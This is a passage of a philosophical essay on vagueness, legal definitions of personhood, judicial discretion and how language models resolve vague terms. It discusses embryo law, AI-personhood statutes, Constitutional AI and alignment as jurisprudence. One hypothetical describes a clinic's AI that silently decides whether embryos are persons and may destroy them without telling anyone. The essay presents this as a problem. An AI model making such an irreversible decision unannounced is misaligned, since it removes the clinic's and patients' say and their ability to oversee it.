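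Someone can think the couples deserved compensation without thinking an embryo is a person. But the court could give them this particular remedy only by calling the embryos children, and clinics then had to work out what else the word implied. A legislature can avoid this uncertainty by stating the purpose of a definition, for instance by creating a separate claim for lost embryos.

Some states have also stipulated in advance that AI systems are not legal persons. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, and all three also exclude animals and features of the environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would both deny AI systems legal personhood and declare them nonsentient. A state can decide who may own property or sue in its courts, but it can't determine by law whether a system can feel. The laws also apply regardless of what a system can do, so they would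 exclude version 1,000 of the building-control program as well as version 1. The term "artificial intelligence" has borderline cases too, such as a woman whose neurons doctors replace one by one with electronic parts.

### A judge with a borderline case

Lawmakers can't remove all vagueness, so judges have to decide cases that a statute leaves unclear. In the standard example, an ordinance bans vehicles from a park and a teenager arrives on a skateboard. Silk (2019), in *Theories of Vagueness and Theories of Law*, discusses Scott Soames's argument that epistemicists, who think vague words have hidden boundaries, can't explain why such a vague ban is useful. If the council wanted to reduce pollution, a judge should let the skateboard in, but if it wanted to prevent collisions on crowded paths, the judge should keep it out. Soames thinks this shows how vague words let lawmakers leave hard cases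 to people who will know more. But if "vehicle" has a hidden boundary, he argues, the judge must first guess which side the skateboard is on. That guess would be the same for either purpose, because skateboards are more like cars than like things that are clearly not vehicles.

Silk replies that epistemicists think the way people use a word fixes its boundary, and that the council's purpose may be part of how it used "vehicle". If so, the purpose is evidence about what the ordinance means, and the two judges can reach different verdicts.

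Timothy Endicott raises a larger worry about the rule of law, the ideal that public rules should guide and constrain officials. If a statute doesn't settle a case, nothing in it constrains the judge. Endicott accepts that the law is sometimes indeterminate and revises the ideal to allow for this. He thinks epistemicists can avoid the problem because they believe there is always a right answer. But as Silk points out, an answer nobody can know doesn't constrain anybody, and the public will find the verdict just as arbitrary.

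Silk concludes that a theory of vagueness settles little about how judges should decide cases. An epistemicist can add a legal rule that permits judges to decide borderline cases either way. Someone who thinks that "vehicle" is indeterminate can add a rule that requires judges to treat the word as having one fixed standard. In both combinations, what judges may or must do depends on the added rule, which needs a justification from political philosophy or legal practice.

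The theories may still affect what a judge can honestly say. Sorensen argues that a judge can't know the answer in an absolute borderline case, so a judge who announces that the skateboard *is* a vehicle claims to have found something she couldn't have found. She could avoid this by saying the ordinance leaves the case open and that she will treat skateboards as vehicles to prevent collisions. Opinions written this way would be more candid, though losing parties might find them harder to accept.

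Such a decision may not change the skateboard's nature even in a thin sense. Silk compares it to the old joke about calling a horse's tail a leg. If "leg" meant "tail", the sentence "horses have one leg" would be true, but horses would have as many legs as before. Similarly, if a court starts to call embryos "children", the sentence "embryos are children" may become true in court, but the embryos themselves won't have changed.

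### Whether a convention can change what we owe

A stipulated line can change what people owe each other as well as what the police enforce, because promises and agreements create real obligations. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, asks when promises and agreements can also settle a question that morality leaves indeterminate. His example is a street with no custom about noisy parties. Stopping at 8 pm is clearly acceptable, carrying on until 3 am is clearly not, and 11:30 pm is a borderline case. If the residents unanimously agree on midnight, everyone gives up any claim against noise before then and takes on a duty to be quiet afterwards. The agreement makes it determinately permissible to carry on until 11:30.

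Dougherty thinks that a custom can do the same without a meeting, if everyone accepts it and knows that the others do. But neighbours who put up with the noise grudgingly haven't given up their claims. A majority can't waive the claims of a minority that objects, unless the minority accepts majority rule for such questions. A custom also doesn't count if people accept it only because they learned to defer under an oppressive ideology.

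Suppose a doctor must decide whether to perform an abortion when the fetus is a borderline person. The woman has strong reasons, so the doctor would be obliged to help her if the fetus were clearly not a person, but the abortion would be wrong if it clearly were one. However conscientious she is, the doctor may be anguished beforehand and face ambivalent reproach afterwards. It would help if society could settle the matter.

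Dougherty argues that it can do so in only one direction. The reasons against the abortion come from the fetus, and the rest of us can't waive them on its behalf. People can bind themselves not to perform abortions after a certain stage, which adds a duty. They can also agree not to punish or shun those who do perform them, which makes everyone freer without making the act determinately permissible.

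If a 20-day embryo is clearly not a person, its status doesn't make research on it morally doubtful, and extending the 14-day limit on embryo research simply removes a duty that society imposed on itself. If the embryo is a borderline person, the extension removes that duty but leaves the moral doubt. Parliament can make the research legal in either case. Brain death may be different, because a competent adult can consent in advance to organ donation. Her consent gives surgeons a reason that no fetus could give them, though many people deny that anyone can waive the claim not to be killed.

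Henry Richardson defends a larger role for convention. On his view, as Cruft describes it in *Moral powers and the moral community* (2023), the moral community can help determine which actions are right where existing moral norms leave this open. A long public debate about embryos might then help create an answer. But if the moral community consists of persons, this is circular, like asking all the persons who counts as a person.

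### Language models that choose a reading silently

People increasingly ask language models to apply vague words. In 2023 an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depict "sex acts" and used ChatGPT to screen its catalogue. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, give this as an example of *ambiguity collapse*, in which a model settles on one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the ways people normally argue about and justify a meaning. They use "ambiguity" broadly enough to include vagueness. The Bible, for example, is a borderline case of a book that depicts sex acts, but a librarian can't tell this from a "yes" or "no".

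People and institutions also pick one reading all the time, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to. But they see three differences. One model may give the same reading to millions of people. Users tend to treat a model's confident answer as final, whereas they might argue with a colleague. And official decisions normally have an identifiable author, stated reasons and a route of appeal. For example, the Alabama court's reading of "child" was public, and the legislature responded within three weeks.

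Suppose a fertility clinic lets an AI system manage its freezers and instructs it never to harm a person. Before the system can discard unwanted embryos, it has to decide whether they count as persons. If it decides that they do without telling anyone, the clinic may keep paying for storage without knowing why. If it decides that they don't, also without telling anyone, it may destroy something that the clinic's patients regard as a child. Either decision may be defensible, but the people responsible didn't make it.

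Similar choices arise in training AI models. In Constitutional AI, a model criticizes and revises its own answers according to written principles. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied such principles to the same scenarios and disagreed in 85 percent of them about what would benefit humanity. The experimenters wanted to make the principles more precise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues reply that reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, and that complete agreement among the models could be worse because it would make a contested choice look like a fact.

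One proposal is to train models to point out borderline cases and offer several readings. An existing design gives a model several paraphrases of the same policy and sends a case to human staff if the verdicts differ. This should catch many cases that depend on wording. It will miss those in which the model has the same bias under every paraphrase, so a stable verdict doesn't show that a case is clear.

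Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares AI models to judges and proposes using legal theory to guide their training. Both have to extend past examples to new situations, and the examples often support more than one answer. Caputo draws on two accounts of how judges should choose. Ronald Dworkin thought they should look for the principles that best justify the existing law, an approach that resembles Constitutional AI. Cass Sunstein emphasizes analogies between cases, which people can often accept without agreeing on a general theory. This approach resembles training a model on a collection of decided cases. Caputo favours a more sophisticated combination of rules and cases than developers now use.

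Sunstein's approach is attractive for borderline persons because a hospital committee might agree on how to treat a patient who feels pain and recognizes her daughter but can't plan, even if its members would never agree on a definition of "person". But a sorites argument also works by analogy. A system that compared each version of the building-control program only with the one before it would give version 1,000 the same status as version 1. To avoid this, the system would need decided cases from both ends of the series and some way to report that a new case is about equally close to each.
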